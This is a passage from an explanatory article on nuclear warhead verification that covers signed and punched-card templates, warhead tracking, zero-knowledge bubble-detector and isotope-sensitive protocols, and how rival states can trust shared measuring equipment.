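TRIS adds a digital signature to the template. When the machine makes a template, the host and the inspector each supply a random number. The processor on the secret side combines the numbers into a signing key, which neither party can work out from its own number. The processor signs the template, saves it on a small memory chip, and loses the key when the power goes off. At later inspections, the machine checks the signature with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has altered the template.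 The signature doesn't prevent copying, so the host still has to guard the chip.

### A secret on a punched card

*Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) proposes storing the template on a punched card instead of electronically. The host privately measures one of its own warheads, reduces the spectrum to 12 numbers and punches them into the card, along with random padding.

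At the first inspection, a simple reader feeds the card into the machine, which displays the card's hash, a string of 128 characters. This commits the host to the template. The machine then measures a reference item that the inspector has chosen, perhaps from the front of a missile. If the item matches the template, both sides accept the card. At every later inspection, before the machine measures anything, the inspector checks that it displays the same 128 characters.

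The card is still secret, but the host can now keep it without the inspector worrying about a substitution. The inspector keeps only the hash, which is public. This solves the custody problem, but it doesn't show that the machine calculates the hash or the match correctly.

The card also lets the host reveal part of the template, which TRIS cannot do because it signs the data as a whole. The parties lay a mask with holes over the card so that the inspector can read only some of the binary digits. Each count has 24 digits, so if the first 11 are zero, the count must be below 8,192. Another mask uncovers all of band 11, where most of the counts come from a thorium source that calibrates the detector. The inspector knows roughly what that source should contribute and can check that the count is plausible. If relations improve, the host can cut a more revealing mask without changing the card.

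The team tried the comparison on measurements of a 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball, taken in 2017 at the Device Assembly Facility, an American nuclear weapons site. *Punched-Out!!* (Barak, Glaser and colleagues, 2018) shows the template, which ranges from 333 counts in the emptiest band to 110,029 in the fullest. With a cut-off of 30, a genuine item should fail about once in a thousand measurements. All 100 repeat measurements of the ball passed comfortably. Because these compared the ball with its own template, they tested for false alarms but not for missed hoaxes. They also did not test how the method handles the variation that would occur across a stock of ageing warheads, since they used only a bare ball.

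### Tracking warheads instead of measuring them

Pomper, Moon and colleagues (2024), in *Nuclear Verification's Holy Grail*, rely much less on radiation measurements. They start from the fact that the United States and Russia keep stored warheads in a closed system of guarded sites and approved routes, and move them with specially certified equipment. A warhead outside that system would need its own trucks, lifting gear and guards, which an inspector might notice.

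In one scheme, each warhead has a "passport", a record of where it has been and what people have done to it. The host gives the inspector hashes of the records, and the inspector can later challenge the host to reveal a particular entry. The National Research Council had described a similar use of hashes in 2005.

Sensors provide a second set of records. They sit on trucks, railcars, forklifts and gates, never on the warheads, and cannot transmit. If a passport records a transfer from a truck to a train, the sensors should show the truck's door opening at the same time and place. The inspector would see the sensor data at least 30 days late, which would prevent anyone from using it to target a convoy. A zero-knowledge proof could confirm that the two sets of records agree without revealing either.

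Pomper and colleagues demonstrated the passport system to arms control experts in December 2022. The sensors need more work, mainly to protect them from tampering, but the basic technology is cheap. The team found a route-tracking device for about $50, so equipping 2,000 trucks would cost around $100,000 before modifications. They accept that no system will catch all cheating, and keep radiation detectors as a more intrusive option.

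Matching records show that a container has a consistent history, but not that it ever held a real warhead. The National Research Council points out that a host has little reason to pass off a dummy as a weapon when inspectors are confirming a declared stockpile, but more reason when it gets credit for dismantling warheads. Tracking is therefore a sensible basis for a limit on stockpiles, but a treaty that rewards dismantlement needs some check on what is inside the container.

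### Attributes and templates compared

| | Attributes | Templates |
|---|---|---|
| What the parties must agree in advance | The properties to test and a threshold or range for each | A reference item, a method of comparison and an acceptable difference |
| What they must store | No secret data | A secret measurement of the reference item |
| What a pass reveals | The item meets the agreed thresholds | The item resembles the reference item |
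| What the test can miss | Anything that meets the thresholds, including spare plutonium | A hoax within the tolerance, or any copy of a false reference item |
| Where it works best | Items of different types with similar features | Many items of the same type |

Kane and colleagues explain why templates can be stricter than attributes. An attribute's range has to be wide enough to cover every design in the agreement, and the parties have to discuss it openly. Some revealing properties, such as the dimensions of a component, are too secret to discuss. A template can include them because the machine compares the values without anyone stating them.

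Yan and Glaser report that specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat than attributes. Most research nevertheless moved to attributes in the 1990s, partly because concerns about the sensitivity of stored templates remained unresolved. Attribute equipment is also practical because inspectors can test it on unclassified samples.

Attribute tests and templates can be used together. Kane and colleagues suggest quick attribute tests for some items, and templates for closer checks and for resolving anomalies. Tewell lists attribute measurements as one way to establish a template. These measurements could at least rule out a reference item with too little plutonium or the wrong kind.

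## Can an object be verified without its secrets ever being measured?

Attribute and template instruments both take a secret measurement of a warhead and then hide it. In 2014, the physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a comparison that would produce no secret data. Their *Nature* paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, applies the idea of a zero-knowledge proof to physical objects. The inspector may look at all the data, because the data look the same for every genuine warhead.

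### Marbles and buckets

Suppose a host has two bags of 37 marbles each and wants to prove to an inspector that the bags hold the same number without revealing it. The two sides agree on a total of 100, and the host privately puts 63 marbles into each of two buckets. The inspector decides which bag to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. Both buckets hold 100, so the bags match, but the inspector can't tell how many marbles each bag held, because the totals would also be 100 if each bag had held 12 and each bucket 88.

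Now suppose the second bag holds only 30. If the host has put 63 marbles in each bucket, one bucket will end up with 93. The host could put 70 in one bucket to make up the difference, but this works only if the inspector empties the short bag into that bucket. Half the time the inspector will do the opposite, and the buckets will hold 107 and 93.

Two years earlier, Glaser, Barak and Goldston had described a different version in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. It used electronic counters that keep only part of the count and roll over like a car's mileage counter. In their example, a counter can show only the numbers from 0 to 7. The host secretly starts it at 5, the measurement adds 4, and the counter shows 1. Nobody can work out the 4 without knowing the 5. Two counters with the same secret start should still agree if the two items are identical.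 But this detector was hypothetical, and both sides would have had to trust its electronics, whereas the 2014 version needs no electronics in the detector.

### From marbles to neutrons

A bubble detector is a glass tube of gel filled with tiny droplets of a liquid that is hot enough to boil but has not boiled. When a fast neutron hits a droplet, the droplet can turn into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in place, so a second exposure adds bubbles to those from the first, and people can count them in a photograph.

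If the host puts a warhead between a neutron source and an array of these tubes, the thick and dense parts stop more neutrons and the tubes behind them collect fewer bubbles. The pattern is a radiograph, like an X-ray image, and it is highly secret. The inspector therefore never sees it alone. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, describe an inspection as follows:

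1. The two sides agree on *N*<sub>max</sub>, the number of bubbles that a detector would collect in a full exposure with nothing in the beam.
2. The host radiographs its own warheads in private and preloads one set of detectors for each item. If the warhead would let through enough neutrons to make *N* bubbles in a detector, the host exposes that detector beforehand until it has about *N*<sub>max</sub> − *N*.
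3. The inspector chooses the angle of the items and the energy of the neutrons, then decides at random which set of detectors goes with which item. One of the items is the reference item.
4. The host exposes the items to the beam. Each side measures the beam with its own equipment, to make sure that the dose is right.
5. Both sides count the bubbles. An item passes if every detector shows *N*<sub>max</sub>, apart from random variation.
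6. The inspector picks some detectors for a test. Pressure turns their bubbles back into droplets, and a new exposure shows whether they work.

The following invented example has four detectors and an *N*<sub>max</sub> of 1,000.

| Detector | Preload | Genuine item adds | Total | Hoax adds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 520 | **1,120** |
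| 3 | 750 | 250 | 1,000 | 250 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 450 | 550 | 1,000 | 550 | 1,000 |

The hoax lets too many neutrons through to the second detector, perhaps because it has less metal in their path. Random variation would typically change a count of 1,000 by about 32, so an excess of 120 is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Strictly speaking, the host does measure the secret, but in private. The preloaded detectors carry its negative until the exposure is complete, so they must stay covered until then. After a successful exposure, the equipment contains no secret, and the host can let the inspector examine it.

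### The odds of getting away with it

Suppose a host presents one reference item and one hoax. If it preloads both sets of detectors for the reference item, the inspector will detect the hoax every time. Its best chance is to prepare one set for each item and hope that the inspector pairs each set with the item it was prepared for, which happens half the time. Each round requires new preloads and a new random choice, so the chance of going undetected for *n* rounds is (1/2)<sup>*n*</sup>. After five rounds it is 1 in 32, so the inspector catches the host almost 97% of the time. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, a talk at Los Alamos (Glaser and Goldston, 2015), puts the figure at 95%.

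Checking many items together reduces the number of rounds needed. *Designing Protocols for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015) describes a session with 25 items, a reference item and 26 sets of detectors. To hide one hoax among the items, the host must prepare one special set of detectors, and the inspector has only a 1 in 26 chance of pairing that set with the hoax. A single session therefore catches the host 96% of the time.

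With two hoaxes among the 26 objects, the chance of escape falls to 1 in 325, because both special sets must go to the right places. But the chance does not keep falling as hoaxes are added. If all 25 items are hoaxes, only the reference item is different, and the host escapes if it gets the right set. The chance of that is again 1 in 26, for 25 times the gain, so Philippe and his co-authors assume in the 2016 paper that a cheating host would do this.

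These figures assume that the measurement always detects a mismatch. If a mismatched pair passes with probability *β*, the chance of escape with *n* items is at most

1/*n* + *β*(1 − 1/*n*)

For ten items and a *β* of 0.1, this comes to 19%. Philippe and colleagues think a risk of this size may be enough to deter a host. The inspector can further reduce the chance that cheating goes undetected by repeating the test.

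### Why the noise reveals nothing

Real counts always vary randomly, and the size of that variation could reveal the secret. Suppose a genuine item adds 400 bubbles to a detector on average and the host could preload exactly 600. The total would average 1,000, but only the 400 would vary, typically by 20 (its square root). An inspector who saw enough repeats could notice that the totals varied by 20 instead of 32 (the square root of 1,000) and calculate the 400 from that.

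The host avoids this by making the preload with neutrons, so that the preload varies too. Counts of this kind follow a Poisson distribution, the standard description of independent random events that occur at a steady average rate. Its variance, which measures the spread, equals its mean. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is also a Poisson count, so

Poisson(*N*<sub>max</sub> − *N*) + Poisson(*N*) = Poisson(*N*<sub>max</sub>)

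Neither the average nor the spread depends on the secret number *N*. An inspector who knew only *N*<sub>max</sub> could have generated similar numbers on a computer, and so learns nothing from seeing them. By the measure Reinhardt and colleagues proposed, the inspection leaks zero bits about a genuine item's design.

Philippe, Barak and Glaser define a proof of a physical property as perfectly zero-knowledge if the observations have the same distribution for every object that has the property. They also define a weaker version, in which the distributions only have to be statistically indistinguishable, because two warheads built from the same blueprints differ slightly. By their definition, an information barrier with one green light could also be zero-knowledge, if both sides could trust it. The barrier needs complicated equipment to produce its very simple output, whereas the bubble detectors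 are simple but produce an array of numbers that must be flat to keep the secrets hidden.

### What the host has to get right

The proof of secrecy holds only if the host follows the protocol. If the host presents a hoax, the negative and the radiograph will usually not cancel, and the leftover image will show the inspector where the hoax differs from the item the host prepared the detectors for. The designers see this as an extra deterrent to cheating.

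An honest host can also reveal secrets by accident. Sandia National Laboratories held a tabletop exercise on the protocol in September 2014 with experts on radiation detection, cryptography and arms control. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues, reports several ways the protocol could go wrong. If the warhead is slightly out of position, its internal edges appear as lines with too many bubbles on one side and too few on the other. If the neutron dose is too low, part of the preload remains visible, and if the beam never comes on, the inspector sees the complete negative. Errors too small to notice in one inspection could add up to a pattern over many.

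The Sandia panel also expected inspectors to want proof that the equipment can reject a false item. This is a reasonable request, but a rejection leaves an image that probably reveals something about the genuine warhead. One remedy is to shuffle the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that the inspector sees how many are wrong but not where they were. The panel did not know whether the spread of counts could still reveal something about the warhead.

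Glaser and Goldston suggest letting the host check the results first. The parties photograph the detectors but leave the film undeveloped, which fixes the data as a digital commitment would. The host then examines the detectors in private. If it finds no leftover image, it releases them, and the inspector compares them with the photographs. This would protect the host from its own mistakes. But the host could also withhold evidence of a hoax, and Marleau and colleagues warn that this would make the inspector's random choice less useful.

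They conclude that the scheme is not quite a zero-knowledge protocol in the cryptographer's sense. In cryptography, a failed round exposes a cheat, but a genuine warhead can fail by chance. Repeating a round takes a computer almost no time, while each warhead measurement could take tens of minutes to hours. A cryptographic proof also convinces only the person who took part, because an outsider cannot tell whether the transcript is fake. Two governments would usually want the rest of the world to believe the result.

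The panel valued the inspector's last-minute choice more than the comparison with cryptography. That choice could also strengthen other kinds of measurement, because it gives the inspector a real part in a test that the host otherwise controls. But the protocol still needs a genuine reference item, since items that match each other could all be empty containers. The reference item also has to be present at every inspection, whereas systems such as TRIS can store a template and use it for years.

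Sandia later developed CONFIDANTE, a method with no secret preload to expose. According to R&D World, it lets the inspector take the measurement in real time. It compares two objects directly through a patterned mask, one part of which is the negative of the other, and identical objects produce a steady count as the mask turns. Poor alignment could still reveal the objects' outlines.

### Steel cubes at Princeton

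The 2014 paper contained only calculations. Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* describes the simulated object as a ball 19 centimetres across, with concentric rings of polystyrene, tungsten, aluminium, graphite and steel. In the simulations, the method detected when lead replaced the tungsten. Glaser and Goldston also showed results for removing 543 grams of tungsten, 7% of the total, from one part of the outer ring.

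Philippe and his co-authors then built a small version at the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory. They used two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood to represent a warhead. Seven bubble detectors stood in a row behind it, about 110 centimetres from a source of neutrons with an energy of 14 million electronvolts (MeV). The team took ten radiographs of the reference arrangement, preloaded the detectors with the negative, and tested the original arrangement and four altered ones. Each test used ten exposures of about four minutes, with a combined *N*<sub>max</sub> of 1,191 bubbles. The score in the table measures the total difference from a flat result and should be around 7 for a matching object.

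| Object under the hood | Score | Probability of a score this high if the object matched |
|---|---|---|
| Same arrangement | 6.6 | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | 453 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube added or removed (two tests) | 133 and 88 | Practically zero |
| Aluminium cube in place of a steel one | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The experiment detected the larger changes easily. The item with the last, smaller change fails if the parties set the cut-off to allow one false alarm in twenty, but passes if they allow only one in a hundred. Philippe and colleagues recommend a tighter criterion or repeated tests for a difference of this size.

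The results for the matching object were consistent with an inspector learning nothing. They varied more than Poisson counting alone would produce, because they also included errors in the calibration and in the original radiographs. An error in those radiographs could leak information if the host used the same preload for many items, so the host would have to measure its warheads for long enough to make the error negligible. The team also had to correct for bubbles hidden behind others in the photographs and for differences of about 4% in the tubes' sensitivity.

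This is convincing evidence that a negative and a positive can cancel in a real detector, but the experiment was far simpler than a warhead inspection. The team used no uranium or plutonium, tested only one angle and one neutron energy, and measured with a row of seven detectors, which is much coarser than the 5,400-detector array in the 2012 simulations.

Fast neutrons interact in much the same way with different isotopes of an element, so a good radiograph cannot by itself distinguish weapons-grade plutonium from the less valuable plutonium of power reactors. The Princeton group proposes adding a second beam of lower-energy neutrons. If these have about 300 keV (thousand electronvolts) and the detectors respond only above 500 keV, the detectors count mainly neutrons from atoms that the beam has split. In Glaser and Goldston's simulation, this method revealed a change from 93.7% to 81.2%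 plutonium-239 in an eight-centimetre ball, but the 2016 experiment did not test it.

### A foil that scrambles the signal

Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) started from the isotopes instead. Their 2016 paper, *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*, uses an effect called nuclear resonance fluorescence, in which an atomic nucleus can absorb a gamma ray of exactly the right energy and then emit another. These energies differ for each isotope, so they identify it like a fingerprint.

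In the MIT design, a beam with a wide range of gamma-ray energies passes through the warhead. Each isotope in the warhead absorbs some of the gamma rays at energies specific to that isotope. The rest of the beam hits a foil containing the same isotopes, and the foil gives off gamma rays that the detectors record. Lead shielding blocks the detectors' direct view of the warhead. The more uranium-238 the warhead contains, for example, the fewer gamma rays of the right energy reach the foil, and the weaker the signal from the uranium-238 in the foil.

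Only the host knows how much of each isotope the foil contains. If *D* is the thickness of an isotope in the warhead and *X* its thickness in the foil, a simplified model of the signal is

*S* ∝ *e*<sup>−*μD*</sup>(1 − *e*<sup>−*νX*</sup>)

where *μ* and *ν* describe how strongly the material absorbs the gamma rays. The inspector sees *S* but knows neither *D* nor *X*. A thin layer in the warhead with a thin foil can give the same signal as a thick layer with a thick foil. But if the foil stays the same while a candidate replaces the reference item, any significant change in *S* must come from the candidate. The parties can keep the foil under joint custody between the two measurements.

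One measurement could miss a hoax with the right materials in the wrong shape, so the inspector measures both items at random angles, and the host can use a different foil for each angle. Murphy (2016), in *Researchers develop a 'physical cryptography' for secure and accurate accounting*, reports that in a simulation using a model of the warhead from the Black Sea experiment, two 21-second measurements exposed a standard set of hoaxes with a probability above 99.9%. Kemp argued that the remaining ways to fool the system would be harder than building a real warhead.

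### An hour per object

Vavrek, Henderson and Danagoulian (2018), in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence*, tested the foil method on real objects. They had no weapons material, so they used depleted uranium, about 3 millimetres thick, between two layers of plastic that stood in for explosives. The hoax contained lead instead of uranium, with almost exactly the same mass in the path of the beam, so an ordinary radiograph would probably have missed the substitution. They also tested a version with twice as much metal.

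The team measured each object for about an hour and expressed its difference from the reference in standard deviations. The three hoaxes in which lead replaced all the uranium scored 7.9, 9.8 and 10.7. A fourth, in which lead replaced half the uranium, scored 4.6. A genuine object measured again the next day scored 1.7, mostly because the beam had changed. An alarm set at 3 would have caught every hoax and cleared the genuine object, but one set at 5, which chance alone would trigger less than once in a million measurements, would have missed the half-lead hoax.

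Real warheads would be much harder to verify. The test objects put 11 to 17 grams of material in each square centimetre of the beam's path, while published warhead models range from about 50 to 200. The signals from plutonium-239 and uranium-235 are also two to five times weaker than those from uranium-238. The team estimates that its equipment would need more than a year to detect lead substituted for the plutonium in the most difficult model. A dedicated facility, with a beam 200 times as strong and ten times as many detectors, would cost an estimated $5 million and could measure that warhead in about 5 hours per angle, or an easier uranium one in 15 to 20 minutes. These figures are extrapolations, but they suggest that the 21 seconds in the earlier simulation was a best case.

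Vavrek and colleagues say that the method is not zero-knowledge. The inspector sees a spectrum that depends on the warhead, although the foil scrambles it. Each of the spectrum's several peaks gives an equation, and with enough equations and some approximations, an inspector might be able to solve for the thickness of the uranium.

Their remedy is to place extra plates of warhead materials in the beam, in amounts known only to the host. Even a perfect calculation would then give only the combined total for the warhead and the plates, which is an upper limit on what the warhead contains. The foil would no longer need to be secret, so the inspector could check it. The experiment did not include these plates because they would have weakened the beam. The team also postponed a full analysis of the smooth background under the peaks, which might carry information too.

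The foil protects the host because even a detector that secretly recorded everything would record a scrambled signal. Danagoulian told Murphy that "you can't hack the laws of nature", which is a fair description of this protection. But the gamma-ray detectors are electronic, so the inspector still has to be sure that their output matches what they measure.

### Five minutes with neutrons

Slow neutrons offer a faster way to identify isotopes. Many heavy isotopes absorb neutrons strongly at a few particular energies, so the energies missing from a beam that has passed through an object depend on what the object contains. In *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena*, Hecla and Danagoulian simulated a system in which the host builds a mask complementing the shape of the warhead's plutonium core. Together, the object and the mask look uniform, much as the negative and the radiograph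 do in the Princeton protocol. The paper describes the result as a physical zero-knowledge proof.

Engel and Danagoulian (2019), in *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, replaced the complicated mask with a simple filter and tested the method at an accelerator at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute in New York State. A single detector about 15 metres from the source records when each neutron arrives but forms no image. Slower neutrons arrive later, so the arrival time gives each neutron's energy. The host makes the filter from an undisclosed mixture of materials, and it stays in the beam while the parties measure the reference item and then the candidate.

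Molybdenum stood in for plutonium-239 and tungsten for plutonium-240. The reference item was a cylinder 3 centimetres long, with nine parts molybdenum to one part tungsten, roughly the proportions of the two isotopes in weapons-grade plutonium. Each measurement took about five minutes.

| Candidate | Angle | Probability of a difference this large by chance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half tungsten | 0° | Practically zero | Reject |
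| Nine-tenths tungsten | 0° | Practically zero | Reject |
| Right mixture, box instead of cylinder | 0° | 42% | Accept |
| Same box | 45° and 90° | Practically zero | Reject |
| Genuine cylinder | 0°, 45° and 90° | 94%, 98% and 58% | Accept |

The box shows why the angles matter. From the front, it put the same thickness of metal in the beam as the cylinder, so the test could not distinguish them. The difference was obvious when the team turned the box. Hollow spheres are harder to distinguish because two shells with the same thickness but different radii can give the same signal at every angle if they turn about their centres. The inspector would also have to shift the items sideways by random amounts.

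The host needs a new filter for each angle. Otherwise the inspector could compare the results from different angles, cancel out the filter, and learn something about the shape. Engel and Danagoulian simulated a plutonium core with a filter containing 1.8 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium. The inspector could infer only that the core's mass was between zero and well above the amount needed for a chain reaction, a range too wide to be of practical use. Their simulations also suggested that five-minute measurements could detect reactor-grade plutonium or a core that was 2 millimetres too small.

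Even so, they explicitly do not claim that the 2019 method is a zero-knowledge proof. They aim to protect most of the useful information, "but not necessarily all". For example, an inspector might see a gap in the beam that revealed an unexpected element. The host could hide the source of the gap by putting samples of every relevant element in the filter.

The largest practical limitation is that neutrons cannot easily get through a complete warhead. Its explosives would reduce the beam about a thousandfold, so the experiment assumes that someone has already removed the plutonium core. The reference core would therefore have to come from a dismantlement that both sides had watched. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that researchers have since distinguished isotopes with a compact neutron generator instead of a large accelerator, so the equipment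 may become more convenient.

### A Chinese scheme without a reference item

The Princeton and MIT methods can only compare a warhead with a reference item, another warhead of the same design. The China Institute of Atomic Energy has proposed replacing the reference item with a neural network, a program that learns from examples. Lyu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* that a reference item could leak secrets and that inspectors cannot be sure it is genuine.

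In this scheme, a neutron source splits some of the uranium-235 in the warhead, and the resulting neutrons pass through a polyethylene wall to an array of 1,024 bubble detectors. The wall has 400 holes, and the host fills 60% of them with polyethylene rods, which scatter the neutrons, in a random pattern that the inspector does not know. In the simulation, the counts show a round object without the wall, but the outline disappears when the wall is added. The network then uses the counts to determine whether the object contains enough highly enriched uranium for a weapon.

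The two sides would train the network together on simulated warheads and fakes, starting from the host's declaration of its material. In one fake, the uranium-235 content falls from 96.3% to 49%, and in another, 4 of the core's 12 kilograms of uranium are missing. Both produce visibly fewer neutrons. Lyu and colleagues report that the trained network makes the right distinctions, but they give no error rates, and all the work was done in simulation. The project has cleared only its first step, according to The Star's *China unveils world's first AI nuke inspector* (2025).

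The scheme's secrecy is also less well proven than its name suggests. It uses random challenges, as a zero-knowledge protocol does, but a blurred image is much weaker evidence of secrecy than the Poisson argument, which shows that the counts are equally likely for every genuine item.

Another drawback of giving up the reference item is that the network accepts loose pieces of uranium with the same mass and enrichment as a warhead's core. Lyu and colleagues count this as a success, because it suggests that the answer does not depend on the secret design. But it also means the network is performing an attribute test, with the weakness that all such tests share. Both sides would also have to trust a computer again, because a program would produce the result.

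## How can two rivals trust the same measuring device?

An information barrier hides the measurement from the inspector, along with most of the evidence that the answer is true. The two sides then have to settle whether the device itself can be trusted. Kouzes and Fuller (2001), in *Authentication of Monitoring Systems for Non-Proliferation and Arms Control*, expect the host to supply the equipment in most inspections of secret items, to protect its information. But a host that owns the weapon, builds the device and controls the room could design "a machine that always gives you a green light", as Glaser puts it in Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019). If the inspector supplies the device instead, the host has to worry that it secretly records the warhead's spectrum.

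Authentication is how the inspector gains confidence that the equipment gives true answers, and certification is how the host makes sure that it is safe to use and leaks nothing. In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz reduces both to the single standard that the equipment must do what the parties agreed and nothing else.

The "nothing else" is hard to establish because a machine can give the right answer for every test sample and still contain what Kouzes and Fuller call a "hidden switch", a feature that the host triggers only during the real inspection. Performance tests will not reveal it. The AVNG's open mode has this weakness, since it shows that the machine can measure correctly but not that it will do so when the lights are the only output.

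Leaks can be just as hard to find. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, recommends testing for radio signals, sound and stray signals on cables, and checking what normal operation reveals. For example, a short counting time suggests a strong source, so an inspector who times the measurement might learn something about the source even if the machine is perfectly shielded.

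### Chips that nobody can check

Opening the box and comparing every part with the drawings works for wires and circuit boards, but a modern barrier is likely to contain chips with millions of components around 50 nanometres across. Kowitt and colleagues note that this is much too small for X-ray imaging to resolve. In *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, Philippe and d'Errico (2020) add that people can tamper with hardware below the level of a single transistor. Chips in AI data centres present the same problem.

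What a programmable chip does depends on its program, so even a perfect picture of the chip would not be enough to show what it does. Brotz suggests checking each stage of development against the one before it: the circuit diagram against the agreed list of functions, the board against the diagram, the compiled program against the source code. If the parties already have a trusted copy of a program, checking another copy is easy, because a single changed bit will show. Deciding whether a new design does only what the list allows is much harder, and Brotz says that many of the tools for this are still being researched or do not exist.

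### The last private look

Each side also wants to be the last to examine the machine in private. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) treats this as the central conflict, since whoever goes last could alter the machine. Buying an ordinary commercial instrument does not avoid the conflict. Brotz considers an instrument host-supplied if the host was the last to have it alone, regardless of who made it.

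The inspector also cannot count on examining the machine afterwards. MacArthur and colleagues warned in 1998 that equipment that has measured a classified object may itself become classified and stay so after the object is removed. The inspector must therefore do most of the checking beforehand, unless the designers can ensure that the equipment becomes unclassified again when it is empty.

The 2012 Los Alamos plan is meant to satisfy both the host and the inspector. They design the system together, and the host then certifies several identical copies. The inspector chooses one copy at random for the inspection and at least one other to take home and examine however it likes. The rest stay under joint seal as spares. Finally, the two sides test the inspection copy together on site and use it to measure the warhead.

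The host is the last to examine the copies in private, so it knows that every copy is safe. But it cannot know which copy will go to the inspector's laboratory, so any copy it has rigged might be the one tested. Kouzes and Fuller call random selection perhaps the most powerful authentication tool, although it uses up equipment. Tolk adds that the tests are often destructive and that the inspector cannot use this method on a system that has already measured a secret item.

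Joint design is easier than the conflict suggests, because both sides mostly want the same kind of machine. The 2012 paper lists 14 design principles, such as simplicity, full documentation and parts that people can inspect, and only four matter to just one side. Finding something the two sides can test together is harder. Britain and Norway used cobalt-60 in their joint barrier partly because it let them discuss every technical problem freely, according to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*.

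MacArthur and colleagues assume that both governments want the agreement to work. This is a large assumption, but it is partly justified because under most treaties each side takes its turn as host, and either can veto a design it distrusts. They also admit that nobody had thoroughly studied which tests a host would allow on site. For instance, inspectors would find it difficult to put a test source into the machine without the host knowing which source it is, and a test the host can recognise is little use for detecting a hidden switch.

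In a newer design from Sandia, described in *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024), the host supplies the hardware that handles secret data, and the inspector supplies the program that runs on it. Each side also supplies its own unit for communicating with the user. The host can then be more confident that the hardware cannot send secrets out, and the inspector can be more confident that the calculation is the right one. The inspector still needs some assurance that the host's hardware runs the program faithfully.

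Other methods make tampering harder to do or easier to notice. Tolk recommends buying parts anonymously where possible, so that an adversary does not know which ones to alter. Li, Vavrek and Peisert detected tampering by running a used detector and an untouched reference unit through the same random settings and comparing the results (*Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers*, 2026).

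### How much protection do ten copies give?

Random selection can also protect the host. Engel and Danagoulian suggest that the inspector could supply *n* copies of the equipment and let the host examine all but two of them invasively. The parties then use the last two interchangeably. If the inspector has rigged two copies, the probability that both escape examination is

*p* = 2/[*n*(*n* − 1)]

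With ten copies, the host can leave 45 different pairs unexamined. Only one of these is the rigged pair, so the chance that the host leaves it unexamined is 1 in 45, or about 2%.

Kowitt and colleagues repeat the formula as a limit on the chance of any undetected substitution, but this is too optimistic. A single rigged copy escapes detection if it is one of the two that the host leaves alone. With *n* copies, the probability of this is 2/*n*, or 1 in 5 for ten copies.

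| Copies supplied | Two rigged copies both escape | A single rigged copy escapes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 10 | 2 in 5 |
| 10 | 1 in 45 | 1 in 5 |
| 20 | 1 in 190 | 1 in 10 |
| 90 | 1 in 4,005 | 1 in 45 |

A single copy of the measuring device with a hidden recorder may be enough to steal the secret if it is placed beside a warhead. To reduce that risk to 1 in 45, the inspector would have to supply 90 copies, and the host would have to take 88 of them apart.

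Both formulas also assume that the host chooses at random and that a destructive examination always finds the tampering. The second assumption is doubtful for modern chips. If the host cannot recognise a rigged chip under a microscope, examining eight machines will not help much more than examining one. Random selection works best on equipment simple enough for people to understand completely, which is why older and cruder electronics are of interest.

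### A computer from the 1980s

Kouzes and Fuller suggested in 2001 that an older processor might be better than a newer one full of unnecessary features. In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (2019), Kütt and Glaser observe that few designers of information barriers achieved the simplicity most of them praised. The American prototype that measured six attributes needed five computers, and its successor ran Windows XP. Kütt and Glaser write that after about thirty years of work, no system had satisfied both a host measuring secret items and an inspector who wanted high confidence in the result.

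Kütt and Glaser's own machine is an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Hobbyists and engineers have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working replica from separate transistors. Kütt and Glaser doubt that anyone understands another processor as well at the transistor level.

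They give two reasons to trust the chip. A chip this weak has little room for hidden functions, since the whole program for the inspection is only about 4,000 bytes. It is also implausible that a manufacturer in the 1970s or 1980s planted a flaw that would defeat a warhead detector nobody had yet designed.

The Apple, like TRIS, compares an item with a template. A sodium iodide detector records 262,144 gamma rays, which should take two to three minutes at the rates expected in an inspection. The computer sorts them into 256 channels, merges these into 12 broad bands and calculates a chi-square score. The team tested it with cobalt-60 as the genuine item and the same cobalt-60 plus a weak caesium-137 source as the false one. The scores from 150 measurements of each fell into two clearly separate groups.

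This shows that an old home computer can do the calculation, but it is weaker evidence that two rivals could trust the whole instrument. The argument for trusting old hardware applies to the computer but not to the two cards the team built for it, one with a commercial power supply module and the other with a chip that digitises the signal. The machine also stops after a fixed number of counts, so the time it takes could reveal how strong the source is, which is the leak Tolk describes. A version for real inspections would have to address this leak.

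The parties would also need to know that a supposedly old chip really is old. Factories still make the 6502, and a new chip in the right package could contain anything. Kütt and Glaser planned to compare chips with the known design using an X-ray microscope, or to confirm their age directly. The 6502's large features make imaging easier. The chip dates from 8-micrometre manufacturing technology, a scale 160 times as large as the 50 nanometres at which ordinary X-ray imaging fails.

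### Five hundred parts and no computer

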